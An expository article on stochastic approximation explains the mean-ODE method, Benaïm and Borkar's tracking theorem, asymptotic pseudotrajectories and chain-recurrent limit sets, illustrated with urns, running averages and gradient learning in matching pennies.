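# Stochastic approximation for learning dynamics: the framework of Benaïm and Borkar and its limits with many learners

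## Learning rules, averaged updates and differential equations

Stochastic approximation is the branch of probability theory that studies procedures for adjusting a number, or a list of numbers, a little at a time in response to noisy observations. These procedures include stochastic gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks, many algorithms in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), and many of the rules that economists use to model people who learn a game by playing it. The central technique is to replace the noisy procedure with an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which assigns a velocity to every position, and to use the equation's solutions to work out the procedure's long-run behaviour. The mathematician Michel Benaïm and the engineer Vivek Borkar developed the form of the technique now used for learning in games and reinforcement learning.

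### The recursion

Stochastic approximation began with the practical problem of finding the dose to which, say, 30% of subjects respond, when each trial shows only whether one subject responded. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, proposed starting from a guess and correcting it after every trial. With a target of 30%, a response lowers the next dose by 0.7 times a small step, and a non-response raises it by 0.3 times the same step. At the right dose, these corrections cancel on average. At a dose to which half the subjects respond, the average correction is 0.2 steps downwards.

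In general form, the recursion is

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n) × ( h(x(n)) + M(n+1) ).

Here x(n) is the parameter after n updates, such as a dose, the weights of a network, or the probability that a player chooses some action. The positive number a(n) is the step size, or learning rate. The function h is the averaged update, meaning the expected update at a given parameter value. M(n+1) is the noise, the difference between the actual update and the averaged one. The learner observes only the sum of h and M.

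This form covers more rules than it may seem to. In *Stochastic Approximation*, Borkar (2008) starts from any rule that moves x by a(n) × f(x(n), ξ(n+1)), where the ξ are independent random inputs with the same distribution. The rule fits the form if h(x) is the expected value of f(x, ξ) and M is the remainder. Given everything that has happened so far, the remainder has expected value zero, which makes it martingale difference noise. It may still depend on the past in other ways, as in the dose experiment, where the spread of the noise changes with the current dose.

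### The mean ODE and its clock

Without the noise, the recursion is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. The equation is

dx/dt = h(x),

and its usual name is the mean ODE. Time in this equation is not the number of updates. Each update moves the clock forward by its own step size, so after n updates the clock reads t(n) = a(0) + a(1) + … + a(n−1). Ljung (1976), in *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms*, called this quantity "fictitious time".

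Ljung also gave a heuristic reason why the noise should become negligible. Over a block of consecutive updates late in the run, short enough in clock time that x barely moves, the total change is roughly h(x) times the sum of the step sizes, plus a sum of noise terms that largely cancel. Suppose the block has k updates with step size a, and each noise term is independent with standard deviation σ. The systematic part is h(x) × ka, while the noise part is typically about σa√k. If the block covers a fixed stretch of clock time T = ka, the noise part equals σ√(aT), which goes to zero with the step size. Making this rigorous takes conditions on the noise, on h and on how fast the steps shrink. In particular, the step sizes must add up to infinity, because otherwise the clock stops at some finite time and the process can freeze short of where the differential equation leads.

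### A running average

The running average of random draws shows all of this in a case simple enough to solve by hand. Let Y(1), Y(2) and so on be independent draws from a distribution with mean μ, and let x(n) be the average of the first n. One more draw changes the average to

x(n+1) = x(n) + (1/(n+1)) × ( Y(n+1) − x(n) ).

The step size is 1/(n+1), the averaged update is μ − x, and the noise is Y(n+1) − μ. The mean ODE is therefore dx/dt = μ − x. Its solution from x(0) is μ + (x(0) − μ)e^(−t), so the gap between x and μ shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time.

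With step sizes 1/n, the ODE time after n updates is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. It is 14.4 after a million updates and only 21.3 after a billion. To advance by 10 units of ODE time, a run must reach e^10, or about 22,000, times its current number of updates. A run that has made 1,000 updates must reach 22 million. So even if a solution of the ODE nearly settles by time 10, the corresponding experiment can be too long to run in practice.

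The mean ODE also leaves out the noise. In the recursion without noise, the gap to the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so after 10,000 draws it is one ten-thousandth of what it was after the first. The actual average of 10,000 draws has a standard error of σ/√n, which is one hundredth of σ, the standard deviation of a single draw. The ODE gives the correct limit, but most of the remaining error comes from noise.

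### Equilibria, flows and attractors

A running average has only one possible limit, but other processes can have several. Suppose someone adds red and black balls to an urn one at a time. If x is the current fraction of red balls and the next ball is red with probability p(x), then x follows the recursion with step size 1/(n+1) and averaged update p(x) − x. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, discusses a version in which three balls are drawn at random, with replacement, and the new ball takes the majority colour. Then p(x) = 3x² − 2x³, so the averaged update is negative for 0 < x < 1/2 and positive for 1/2 < x < 1.

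An equilibrium of the ODE is a point where h(x) = 0, so a solution starting there stays there. This urn has equilibria at 0, 1/2 and 1. The flow is the map that carries each starting point along its solution for a given time. Here it moves 0.4 towards 0 and 0.6 towards 1, and keeps 1/2 fixed. A set is invariant if the flow carries it exactly onto itself, and an attractor is a compact (closed and bounded) invariant set that uniformly attracts all solutions starting near it. The points 0 and 1 are attractors, but 1/2 is not, since a solution starting at 0.501 tends to 1. Pemantle shows that in the noisy urn, the fraction of red balls tends to 0 or 1 with probability one, and never to 1/2. Which of the two it reaches is random. The economist W. Brian Arthur used urns of this kind to model how one technology locks out another, as VHS did Betamax.

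The ODE is also no help for some urns. In Pólya's urn, the classical model, the next ball is red with probability exactly x. The averaged update is then zero everywhere, so every point is an equilibrium. The fraction of red balls still converges, but to a random limit, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the urn starts with one ball of each colour.

For a single learner that minimises a loss by stochastic gradient descent, the averaged update is minus the gradient of the expected loss. The expected loss therefore decreases along every solution of the mean ODE until the solution reaches a point where the gradient vanishes, so the solution cannot cycle. In general, an attractor can be larger than a single point, such as a closed loop onto which nearby solutions spiral, and such attractors have to be considered once there is more than one learner.

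### Several learners in one vector

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* includes mixed strategies in the definition of a game. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium everyone plays a best response, so no player gains by deviating alone. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) applies the concept to games in which each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others".

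In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let p be the probability that player 1 shows heads and q the probability that player 2 does. Player 1's best response is heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if q is below 1/2. Player 2's best response is tails if p is above 1/2 and heads if p is below 1/2. A player whose opponent shows heads with probability exactly 1/2 can do anything as a best response. The only Nash equilibrium is p = q = 1/2.

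Now let both players learn. After each round, each player works out how much better heads would have done than tails against the coin the opponent actually showed, and shifts the probability of heads by the step size times that difference (stopping at 0 or 1). For player 1 the difference is +2 or −2, and its average is 4q − 2. For player 2 the average is 2 − 4p. Stack the two probabilities into one vector x = (p, q), and the pair of learners follows a single recursion with averaged update h(x) = (4q − 2, 2 − 4p). Inside the square of possible strategies the mean ODE is

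dp/dt = 4q − 2, dq/dt = 2 − 4p.

Its only equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, but solutions do not approach it. The squared distance (p − 1/2)² + (q − 1/2)² stays constant along them, so if a solution starts close enough to the centre to avoid the edges of the square, it circles the centre forever. No loss function could produce this motion. If h were the gradient of some function, the derivative of its first component with respect to q would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to p, but these derivatives are 4 and −4.

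The same stacking works for any number of players. *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) collects all players' strategies into one profile x and all their payoff gradients into one vector v(x), in which each player's entry is the derivative of their payoff with respect to their own strategy. In the paper's template, players add up noisy estimates of these gradients as scores, and a fixed map turns the scores into strategies. This covers gradient methods, multiplicative weights and rules for players who observe only their own payoffs. The averaged update includes the other learners' adaptation rather than treating it as noise. The players generally have no common objective, except in potential games, where v(x) is the gradient of a single function and the players jointly behave like one learner climbing it.

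"Equilibrium" can mean an equilibrium of the ODE or a Nash equilibrium, and the two can differ. At an equilibrium of the ODE in which players follow their payoff gradients, each player's payoff is flat to first order, but a player could be at a local minimum. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that this first-order condition coincides with Nash equilibrium for mixed strategies in finite games, because a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own strategy.

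### Two meanings of "mean field"

Much of the literature calls the averaged update h the "mean field", a phrase that has a different and probably more familiar meaning in physics and economics. Both senses appear in Pemantle's survey, where the "mean vector field" is the averaged update of a stochastic approximation process and "mean-field models" are systems of many urns in which each urn interacts equally with all the others.

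Averaging over noise does not change the number of learners. If each player adjusts one probability, the mean ODE has two variables for the two players of matching pennies and a thousand variables for a game with a thousand players. A population limit goes further and describes a very large group by the distribution of its members' states, without tracking individuals. The averaged update is a good approximation when step sizes are small, whereas the population limit requires a large number of learners who affect one another mainly through the aggregate, so justifying one approximation does not justify the other. Papers on games often add to the confusion by calling the mean ODE the "mean dynamics", as in *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013).

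### From root-finding to general dynamics

Robbins and Monro proved convergence without using a differential equation. They followed the expected squared distance between the current guess and the unknown root, and showed that it goes to zero when there is one unknown and the average response crosses the target level once, from below. They described their restrictions as "severe", and credited a 1946 naval report by Anderson, McCarthy and Tukey with first mentioning the possibility of such a procedure.

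The ODE approach dates from the 1970s. Borkar credits Derevitskii and Fradkov (1974) with pioneering it, and Lennart Ljung's 1977 paper with extending it and bringing it to engineers. Ljung (1986) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that, as a new doctoral student in Lund in 1970, he simulated self-learning classifiers that sometimes converged and sometimes diverged, for no clear reason. The outcome turned out to depend on how a certain function changed sign around the expected limit. His theorems allowed the observations to depend on earlier estimates, as they do when a controller's current settings affect the data it learns from next. Kushner and Clark's 1978 book, *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Constrained and Unconstrained Systems*, related the behaviour of a broad class of algorithms to qualitative properties of differential equations.

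Most of this work dealt with processes that converge to a point. In the classical theorem, the ODE has a stable equilibrium, and the process converges to it if it keeps returning to a compact part of the region from which solutions flow to that equilibrium. Benaïm (1996), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations*, asked whether the ODE still describes the long run when one assumes nothing in particular about its dynamics. He was motivated by heuristic learning rules for neural networks, which researchers had proposed to get around limitations of backpropagation, the standard gradient method, and whose ODEs were not gradient systems. Under the classical conditions on steps and noise, the ODE does still describe the long run of a process that stays bounded, but less precisely. The process settles on a connected set of points that are recurrent for the ODE when arbitrarily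 small errors are allowed along the way. This set may be an equilibrium, a cycle or something more complicated. The earliest natural example Pemantle knew of a stochastic approximation process that follows a limit cycle comes from a 1997 paper by Benaïm.

Benaïm developed the theory with Morris Hirsch in a series of papers in the mid-1990s and set it out in the lecture notes *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999). Borkar came to the subject around 1993–94 from the theory of controlled Markov processes. He regarded those notes as the closest in spirit to his own book, though much more advanced. His book also covers situations common in engineering, such as components that update at different speeds or at different times. Its second edition, *Stochastic Approximation* (Borkar, 2023), has a chapter on noise with heavy tails and long-range dependence, which simple martingale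 difference noise does not cover.

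## When discrete updates follow the differential equation

A learning rule produces separate points, while solutions of the mean ODE are continuous curves, so Benaïm and Borkar both join the points into a path to compare the two. They prove under four assumptions that the distance between this path and solutions of the ODE, measured over a fixed length of clock time, goes to zero as the run continues.

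### The interpolated path

The interpolated process X(t) passes through x(n) when the clock reads t(n), and moves in a straight line from each point to the next:

X(t) = x(n) + ( (t − t(n)) / a(n) ) × ( x(n+1) − x(n) ) for t(n) ≤ t ≤ t(n+1).

Write Φ(s, y) for the point that the flow reaches from y after time s. A continuous path X is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of the flow if, for every T > 0,

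the maximum of | X(t+s) − Φ(s, X(t)) | over 0 ≤ s ≤ T goes to 0 as t → ∞.

This definition comes from Benaïm and Hirsch's *Asymptotic pseudotrajectories and chain recurrent flows, with applications* (1996). It compares the actual path over the next T units of clock time with the ODE solution that starts from the same point, X(t). The comparison restarts at every t, so earlier errors do not count.

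The window has a fixed length in clock time, but later windows contain more updates. With step sizes 1/n, a window of length 1 that opens after 1,000 updates contains about 1,700 of them, and one that opens after a million contains about 1.7 million. Later windows therefore include more noise terms that can cancel one another.

### Two versions of the tracking theorem

Benaïm's 1999 lecture notes prove the result in two parts. Proposition 4.1 involves no probability. It concerns any bounded sequence that follows the recursion with a continuous h whose ODE has unique solutions, and with step sizes that shrink to zero and add up to infinity. The noise must satisfy one condition: in a window of length T that opens at t(n), the largest value of

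| a(n)M(n+1) + a(n+1)M(n+2) + … + a(k−1)M(k) |

must go to zero as n grows, for every T. Then X is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory.

Proposition 4.2 shows that martingale difference noise meets this condition with probability one if the expected value of |M(n)|^q stays below some constant for some q ≥ 2 and the sum of a(n)^(1+q/2) is finite. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) applies both propositions to a market in which each purchase changes the market shares that influence later customers.

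Borkar's book reaches the same conclusion from slightly different assumptions, which *Asymptotic and Finite Sample Analysis of Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximations with Markovian Noise* (2024) restates in full.

| | Benaïm | Borkar |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged update h | Continuous, with unique solutions | Lipschitz |
| Step sizes | Infinite sum; finite sum of a(n)^(1+q/2) | Infinite sum; finite sum of a(n)² |
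| Noise | Zero conditional mean; bounded q-th moment | Zero conditional mean; conditional mean square at most K(1 + \|x(n)\|²) |
| Sequence x(n) | Bounded | Bounded |

A function h is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. For q = 2, the two conditions on the step sizes agree. Benaïm's version allows the steps to shrink more slowly if the noise has finite higher moments. Steps of size n^(−α) require α > 1/2 when q = 2, but only α > 1/3 when q = 4 and α > 1/6 when q = 10. Borkar's version lets the noise grow with x(n), which is useful when the size of an update depends on the current parameters.

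### What each assumption does

**Unique solutions.** If the ODE has several solutions from the same point, it defines no flow to compare with the path. This can happen even when h is continuous. With h(x) = 2√|x|, for example, one solution from x = 0 stays at zero and another is x = t². A learner at zero stays there without noise, but after an upward push of any size, the ODE carries it past 1 within one unit of time.

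The Lipschitz condition guarantees unique solutions and limits how fast two solutions can separate. Benaïm's weaker condition also allows functions such as h(x) = −x ln|x| (with h(0) = 0), which is infinitely steep at zero but whose differential equation still has unique solutions. The theorem still holds under this condition but gives no useful rate, because small gaps can grow very fast. In this example, a solution that starts one millionth from zero is 0.006 away after one unit of time. Neither version covers learning rules whose averaged update is discontinuous.

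**Step sizes.** The step sizes must have an infinite sum. Suppose instead that they are 1/n² from n = 2, with averaged update h(x) = −x and no noise. The rule is

x(n+1) = (1 − 1/n²) x(n).

Since 1 − 1/n² = (n−1)(n+1)/n², most factors cancel when the updates multiply together:

x(N+1) = x(2) × (1·3)/(2·2) × (2·4)/(3·3) × … × (N−1)(N+1)/N² = x(2) × (N+1)/(2N).

The sequence tends to half its starting value, although every solution of dx/dt = −x tends to zero. The step sizes add up to π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, and at that time the ODE solution has fallen to e^(−0.645), or about 0.52, of its starting value. So the recursion follows the ODE fairly well, but it doesn't reach the equilibrium because its steps cover only about 0.645 units of time in total.

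The steps must also shrink, because the recursion holds its velocity fixed during each step while the velocity of the ODE solution keeps changing. With a constant step size, the errors from discretisation and noise settle at a level that depends on that size.

When the noise has zero conditional mean, the noise terms cancel over a window. If it has a constant mean b instead, the path follows dx/dt = h(x) + b rather than dx/dt = h(x). For example, a running average of measurements that are all 0.1 too high converges to μ + 0.1 instead of μ. If the bias tends to zero, the path still follows the original equation, and Benaïm's 1996 theorem includes such a term. Noise that depends on a slowly changing environment can have a non-zero conditional mean at every step even if it averages out over time, so it needs a separate argument.

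The moment condition limits the effect of single large shocks. Suppose the noise terms are independent and symmetric around zero, and the probability that |M(n)| exceeds m is m^(−3/2) for m ≥ 1. Their mean is zero, but their variance is infinite. With step sizes n^(−0.6), which satisfy Borkar's conditions on steps, the noise alone moves x by more than 1 at update n if |M(n)| exceeds n^0.6, which has probability n^(−0.9). The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so such moves keep happening and the path cannot track the ODE. With step sizes 1/n, the probabilities are n^(−3/2) and their sum is finite, so only finitely many such moves occur. Finite variance is thus sufficient but not always necessary.

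The **boundedness** assumption keeps both the speed of the path and the noise under control. Without it, tracking can fail even if there is no noise and h is Lipschitz. Take h(x) = x with step sizes 1/n and x(1) = 1. Then x(n+1) = (1 + 1/n)x(n), so x(n) = n. A solution of the differential equation that starts from n at the same moment runs ahead, and after T units of clock time the gap is close to (e^T − 1)/2. For T = 1 the gap is about 0.86, whether the solution starts at the thousandth update or the billionth, because x(n) grows just fast enough to offset the shrinking steps.

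A stable equilibrium of the ODE does not guarantee that the iterates stay bounded either. Every solution of dx/dt = −x³ tends to zero, but the corresponding recursion with step sizes 1/n and x(1) = 3 goes to −24, then 6,888, and diverges, because each correction overshoots zero by more than the one before.

*Convergence of stochastic approximation via martingale and converse Lyapunov methods* (Vidyasagar, 2023) observes that most proofs by the ODE method assume that the iterates stay bounded rather than prove it. Mixed strategies are automatically bounded because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Estimated values and network weights have no such limits, so their boundedness needs a separate proof, usually using a Lyapunov function that decreases along trajectories when the iterates are large.

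Recent work on interacting learners still uses these conditions, and *Convergence of Multiagent Learning Systems for Traffic control* (2025) lists Borkar's four as the standard ones. They can be quick to check, as in the model from *Interacting Stochastic Systems with Agent-Based Sampling and Connection-Based Reinforcement* (Dahiya, Kaur and Sahasrabudhe, 2026). In one interpretation, each agent in a network holds a belief between 0 and 1 about whether a claim is true. Each agent publicly endorses the claim with a probability that depends on its neighbours' beliefs, and each belief is a running average of the influence of past endorsements. The beliefs are bounded by construction, the step sizes are 1/(t+1), the noise is bounded, and the averaged update is linear and therefore Lipschitz. The remaining step is to analyse the ODE, which has a single equilibrium that attracts every solution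 if a certain matrix is invertible.

### The proof

The proof is easiest to follow in Borkar's setting, where h has a Lipschitz constant L. Gandhi (2019), in *Lecture 6*, gives a step-by-step version. Fix a window of length T that opens at t(n), and let y be the ODE solution with y(t(n)) = x(n). Adding up the updates from n to k − 1 gives

x(k) = x(n) + Σ a(i) h(x(i)) + Σ a(i) M(i+1).

The solution satisfies a similar formula,

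y(t(k)) = x(n) + Σ a(i) h(y(t(i))) + r(k),

where r(k) is the discretisation error, which arises because the solution's velocity changes during each step. The gap between x(k) and y(t(k)) therefore has three sources: discretisation, accumulated noise, and the difference in velocity that results from the gap already present.

Suppose the solution's speed is at most C. During a step of length a(i) it moves by at most C·a(i), so its velocity changes by at most LC·a(i). Over the whole step this contributes an error of at most LC·a(i)². The step sizes in the window add up to at most T, so

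|r(k)| ≤ LCT × (largest step size in the window).

This goes to zero because the steps shrink.

For the noise, let S(k) be the sum of a(i)M(i+1) from i = n to k − 1. Because each term has zero mean given the past, S is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. For the same reason, the cross terms vanish when one computes the mean square of S(k), which leaves at most σ² Σ a(i)², where σ² bounds the mean square of the noise. The proof needs S to be small throughout the window and not only at its end, and Doob's martingale inequality provides this:

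probability that |S(k)| reaches ε somewhere in the window ≤ σ² Σ a(i)² / ε².

With σ = 1, step sizes near 0.001 and T = 1, the window has about 1,000 updates and Σ a(i)² is about 0.001. The probability that the accumulated noise reaches 0.1 at any point in the window is then at most 10%. With step sizes near 0.0001, it is at most 1%.

Borkar uses the condition that the sum of a(n)² is finite to prove convergence of the noise with probability one. Under this condition, the accumulated noise converges over the entire run, so the total noise added after update n tends to zero as n grows. For independent noise with a fixed variance, Borkar cites a theorem of Kolmogorov that the accumulated noise converges if and only if the sum of a(n)² is finite.

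Tracking does not require this much. The noise within a window must tend to zero over successive windows, but its total over all windows can be infinite. If the noise has a bounded q-th moment, a stronger martingale inequality bounds the probability that the noise reaches ε in a window by a constant times the sum of a(i)^(1+q/2) over that window, divided by ε^q. If the sum of a(i)^(1+q/2) over the whole run is finite, so is the sum of these probabilities, and by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the noise reaches ε in only finitely many windows.

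It remains to control how the gap feeds on itself. Let E(k) = |x(k) − y(t(k))|, and let δ be a bound on the discretisation error and the accumulated noise together. The Lipschitz condition gives

E(k) ≤ δ + L Σ a(i) E(i).

Call the right-hand side R(k). It starts at δ, and each update multiplies it by at most 1 + L·a(k), as with compound interest. Since 1 + u ≤ e^u for every u, the gap satisfies

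E(k) ≤ δ × (1 + L·a(n)) × … × (1 + L·a(k−1)) ≤ δ exp(LT).

This is the discrete form of Grönwall's inequality. *Optimal Rate of Convergence for Quasi-Stochastic Approximation* (2019) states the continuous form, in which z(t) ≤ α + β∫₀ᵗ z(s) ds implies z(t) ≤ αe^(βt). As n grows, δ goes to zero and exp(LT) stays fixed, so the gap at the update times vanishes. Between updates, both curves move by an amount proportional to the step size, which also goes to zero.

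When h has no Lipschitz constant, a compactness argument replaces the last step. For any sequence of later and later windows, some subsequence of the paths over those windows converges. The limit solves the ODE, so by uniqueness it is the solution from the limiting starting point. This proves tracking but gives no formula for the error.

### How fast the error bound grows

The factor exp(LT) limits what the theorem can guarantee about a finite run. For matching pennies, where h = (4q − 2, 2 − 4p), the Lipschitz constant is 4 and one lap around the centre takes π/2 units of clock time. The factor is about 55 for T = 1, 535 for one lap, and 2 × 10^17 for T = 10. Dividing δ by ten extends the time covered by the guarantee by only (ln 10)/4, or 0.58 units, a little over a third of a lap. With step sizes 1/n, the noise part of δ falls roughly like 1/√n, so dividing it by ten takes about 100 times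 as many updates.

The constant can be even larger, because Borkar's proof also uses Grönwall's inequality to bound C when nothing else limits the solution's speed. This multiplies the discretisation part by another factor of exp(LT).

These are worst cases, since L measures how steep h is but not whether solutions move closer together or further apart. In matching pennies, solutions circle the centre at a constant distance from one another, so a small error does not grow. For the urn in which the majority colour of three drawn balls decides the next ball, L = 1, and the bound on error growth for T = 10 is a factor of about 22,000. Small errors near the unstable equilibrium at 1/2 grow by a factor of only e^5, or about 150, and those near the attractor at 0 shrink by a factor of about 22,000.

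Tracking how each error evolves along the flow of the differential equation gives sharper estimates. *A Concentration Bound for Stochastic Approximation via Alekseev's Formula* (2015) does this with Alekseev's formula, which accounts for contraction near a stable equilibrium. Its bound is tighter than earlier ones based on Grönwall's inequality and covers step sizes of 1/(n+1)^μ for every μ between 0 and 1, but it requires h to be twice continuously differentiable.

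### Close on every window, but not for ever

The theorem compares the path with a new solution at every starting time. It does not guarantee that any one solution stays close to the path for the rest of the run, because errors that are negligible in each window can add up over infinitely many windows. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that conclusions about the limit of the process require further assumptions about the stability of the ODE.

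In matching pennies, the errors add up even without noise. The averaged update is perpendicular to the line from the centre to (p, q), and its length is four times the distance r from the centre. By Pythagoras, one update with step size a therefore multiplies r² by 1 + 16a². Suppose the step sizes are 1/√n, and the players are at r = 0.1 after a million updates. The next lap increases r by a little over 1%, and later laps increase it by less. After about 135 laps, or some 220,000 updates, r reaches 0.5, the edge of the square, while the ODE solution from the same starting point stays at r = 0.1. If the step sizes are instead 1/n, starting from n = 1,000 so that the first step is equally small, r grows by less than 1% over all later updates, because the sum of a(n)² is finite.

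In a second example, which Benaïm and Hirsch take from earlier work by Ball, the path and the ODE solutions end differently even though the tracking error vanishes. A point moves around a circle, and its angle θ follows dθ/dt = cos²θ. The angle never decreases, and every solution comes to rest at 90° or 270°. Now add a disturbance that fades away, such as 1/(1+t):

dθ/dt = cos²θ + 1/(1+t).

Over a window of length T starting at time t, the disturbance directly adds at most T/(1+t) to the angle, so the disturbed path is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory. But the integral of 1/(1+t) is infinite, so the point keeps going around the circle forever. At t = 10,000, half a lap takes about 314 units of time, and the point spends nearly all of that time moving slowly past a resting place, so in most windows of length 10 it would appear to have stopped.

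Benaïm shows that the set of points to which a stochastic approximation process keeps returning need not be the long-run limit of any solution of the ODE. He also shows that the process approaches a single solution if the step sizes shrink fast enough for that ODE.

The underlying result of Benaïm and Hirsch requires the errors within windows to decay exponentially in clock time, and faster than the flow contracts in any direction. On the circle, a disturbance that decays exponentially meets this condition, and the point then comes to rest. With step sizes c/n, clock time t is about c ln n after n updates, and the noise in a window is of order 1/√n, or e^(−t/(2c)). The condition therefore holds if the flow contracts more slowly than e^(−t/(2c)). A smaller c makes this easier but also slows the clock. With step sizes n^(−0.6), the noise in a window falls only like a power of t, so the result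 does not apply.

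## The sets where a learning process can settle

Ball's point goes around its circle forever, even though every solution of the undisturbed ODE comes to rest. A tracking path can therefore end up in places that are not limits of ODE solutions, and a complete list of where it can end up has to allow for small errors that never stop entirely. Charles Conley and Rufus Bowen developed the necessary concepts in the 1970s for the general study of flows, and Benaïm brought them into stochastic approximation.

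The limit set of a sequence x(n) consists of the points it keeps coming close to. A point p is in the set if, for every ε > 0, x(n) is within ε of p for infinitely many n. If the sequence converges, its limit set is a single point. The limit set of an ODE solution is defined the same way, with time in place of n.

### Returning with small errors

At an equilibrium, a solution never leaves its starting point. On a periodic orbit, it comes back exactly after a fixed time. A point in the limit set of a solution need not be of either kind, but some solution passes close to it again and again. Chain recurrence is weaker still. A chain from a to b, with tolerance ε and minimum time T, is a finite list of points a = y(0), y(1), …, y(k) = b and times s(i) ≥ T such that

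| Φ(s(i), y(i)) − y(i+1) | < ε for i = 0, …, k − 1.

A chain from a to b follows the ODE for at least time T, jumps by less than ε, follows the ODE again, and so on until it reaches b. Without the minimum time, small jumps alone could cross any connected region. A point is chain recurrent if, for every ε and T, some chain leads from it back to itself. Benaïm describes the points that pass this test for a given ε as those that would seem periodic to someone who knew positions only to accuracy ε. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), the jumps are round-off errors that an agent can manipulate.

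A compact invariant set L is internally chain transitive if, for every ε and T, a chain within L leads from any point of L to any other. Equilibria, periodic orbits and the limit sets of bounded solutions have this property, as do some other sets.

### A circle on which every solution converges

Benaïm's first example is a flow on a circle that has two equilibria and never moves backwards. One such flow is Ball's, turned by 90 degrees:

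dθ/dt = sin²θ.

Its equilibria are now at 0° and 180°, and these two points are the only limit sets of solutions.

Small jumps, however, can keep a point moving around the circle for ever. Along a solution, the cotangent of θ falls at a constant rate of 1, so the trip from 0.01 radians past one equilibrium to 0.01 radians short of the next takes 2 × cot(0.01), or about 200 units of time. A jump of 0.02 radians then carries the point across the equilibrium, and the next half-lap begins. Smaller jumps also work, with more time between them, so the whole circle is internally chain transitive.

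The half-circle from 0° to 180° shows why the definition confines chains to the set. It is compact and invariant, and each of its points is chain recurrent in the full circle. But a chain from 180° back to 0° has to go through the other half, so the half-circle is not internally chain transitive.

Pemantle compares this flow with one that runs the other way on one half, as dθ/dt = sin θ does, so that both halves lead from 0° to 180°. A point near 180° returns there after any small jump, so no chain gets back to 0°, and only the two single equilibria are internally chain transitive. He also states that a compact invariant set is internally chain transitive exactly when the flow, restricted to that set, has no attractor smaller than the set itself. Under the second flow, 180° is an attractor, so the whole circle is not internally chain transitive. Under the first flow, 180° is not an attractor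 because it attracts points from one side only.

### The limit set theorem and its converse

The limit set of any bounded asymptotic pseudotrajectory is connected and internally chain transitive, by the limit set theorem of Benaïm and Hirsch. If a learning rule satisfies the assumptions of the tracking theorem, its limit set therefore has these properties with probability one.

The proof builds a chain from pieces of the path. Let p and q be two points of the limit set L. Choose a late time when the path is near p and a much later time when it is near q, and cut the path between them into pieces lasting between T and 2T. For each piece, the ODE solution from its starting point finishes close to its endpoint, so the positions at the cuts form a chain with small jumps. These positions may lie outside L, but a bounded path converges to its limit set, so each has a point of L nearby. Replacing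 the positions with these points changes the jumps only slightly, because the flow is continuous over times up to 2T.

The theorem extends the classical result about stable equilibria to larger attractors. Suppose L contains a point whose solution flows to an attractor A. Since L is invariant and closed, it contains that solution and its limit points, which lie in A. The part of A inside L is then an attractor for the flow on L. L has no attractor smaller than itself, so all of L lies in A. A process that keeps returning to a compact part of the region from which solutions flow to A must therefore approach A, whether A is a point or a cycle.

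For other flows, the theorem narrows the possibilities much less. When two players of matching pennies follow their payoff gradients, the solutions are circles around the Nash equilibrium. A series of small jumps outward or inward can lead from any circle to any other. The centre, each circle, and every ring or disc of circles around the centre are all internally chain transitive, so the theorem alone does not determine which of these sets the process settles on.

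The theorem cannot be strengthened under the same assumptions. Benaïm shows that for any locally Lipschitz h, any decreasing step sizes that tend to zero and have an infinite sum, and any internally chain transitive set L, some bounded sequence follows the recursion with errors that vanish over windows and has exactly L as its limit set. The construction, which Benaïm and Hirsch carry out for general flows, starts from a list of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point of L. It joins each point to the next by a chain inside L, with tolerances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and replaces the jumps with short continuous detours. The resulting path keeps visiting every part of L while its errors tend to zero.

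The converse implies that any stronger conclusion requires further assumptions about the noise, the step sizes or the ODE. It does not imply that independent noise will lead a process around every internally chain transitive set, because the errors in this construction are chosen deliberately, whereas a learner's noise is usually random.

The argument uses few properties of differential equations, so it carries over to other kinds of dynamics. Goebel and Teel (2026), in *Chain transitivity in generalized hybrid dynamics*, prove a version for hybrid systems, which alternate between continuous motion and sudden jumps. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a version for differential inclusions, where the velocity at a point can take any of several values.

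### A planar process that circles for ever

Ordinary random noise can also keep a process moving when every ODE solution converges. Benaïm's lecture notes of 1999 make this point with a planar example. An earlier planar example of his has the following ODE, in which r is the distance from the origin and θ the angle:

dr/dt = r(1 − r²), dθ/dt = r² sin²θ.

Solutions that start away from the origin approach the unit circle and converge to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The origin is a third, unstable equilibrium. The internally chain transitive sets are these three points and the unit circle.

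Now let noise act on the angle, which keeps counting upwards after each lap:

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + a(n) × ( r(n)² sin²θ(n) + ξ(n+1) ).

The ξ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The term with sin²θ is never negative, so adding up the updates gives

θ(n) ≥ θ(0) + S(n), where S(n) is the sum of a(i)ξ(i+1) for i < n.

The variance of S(n) is one third of the sum of the squared step sizes. If that sum is infinite, then with probability one S(n) eventually exceeds any given level. The angle does too, so the process goes around the circle forever. Steps of size 1/√n have this effect, yet they satisfy the conditions of the tracking theorem because bounded noise has finite moments of every order.

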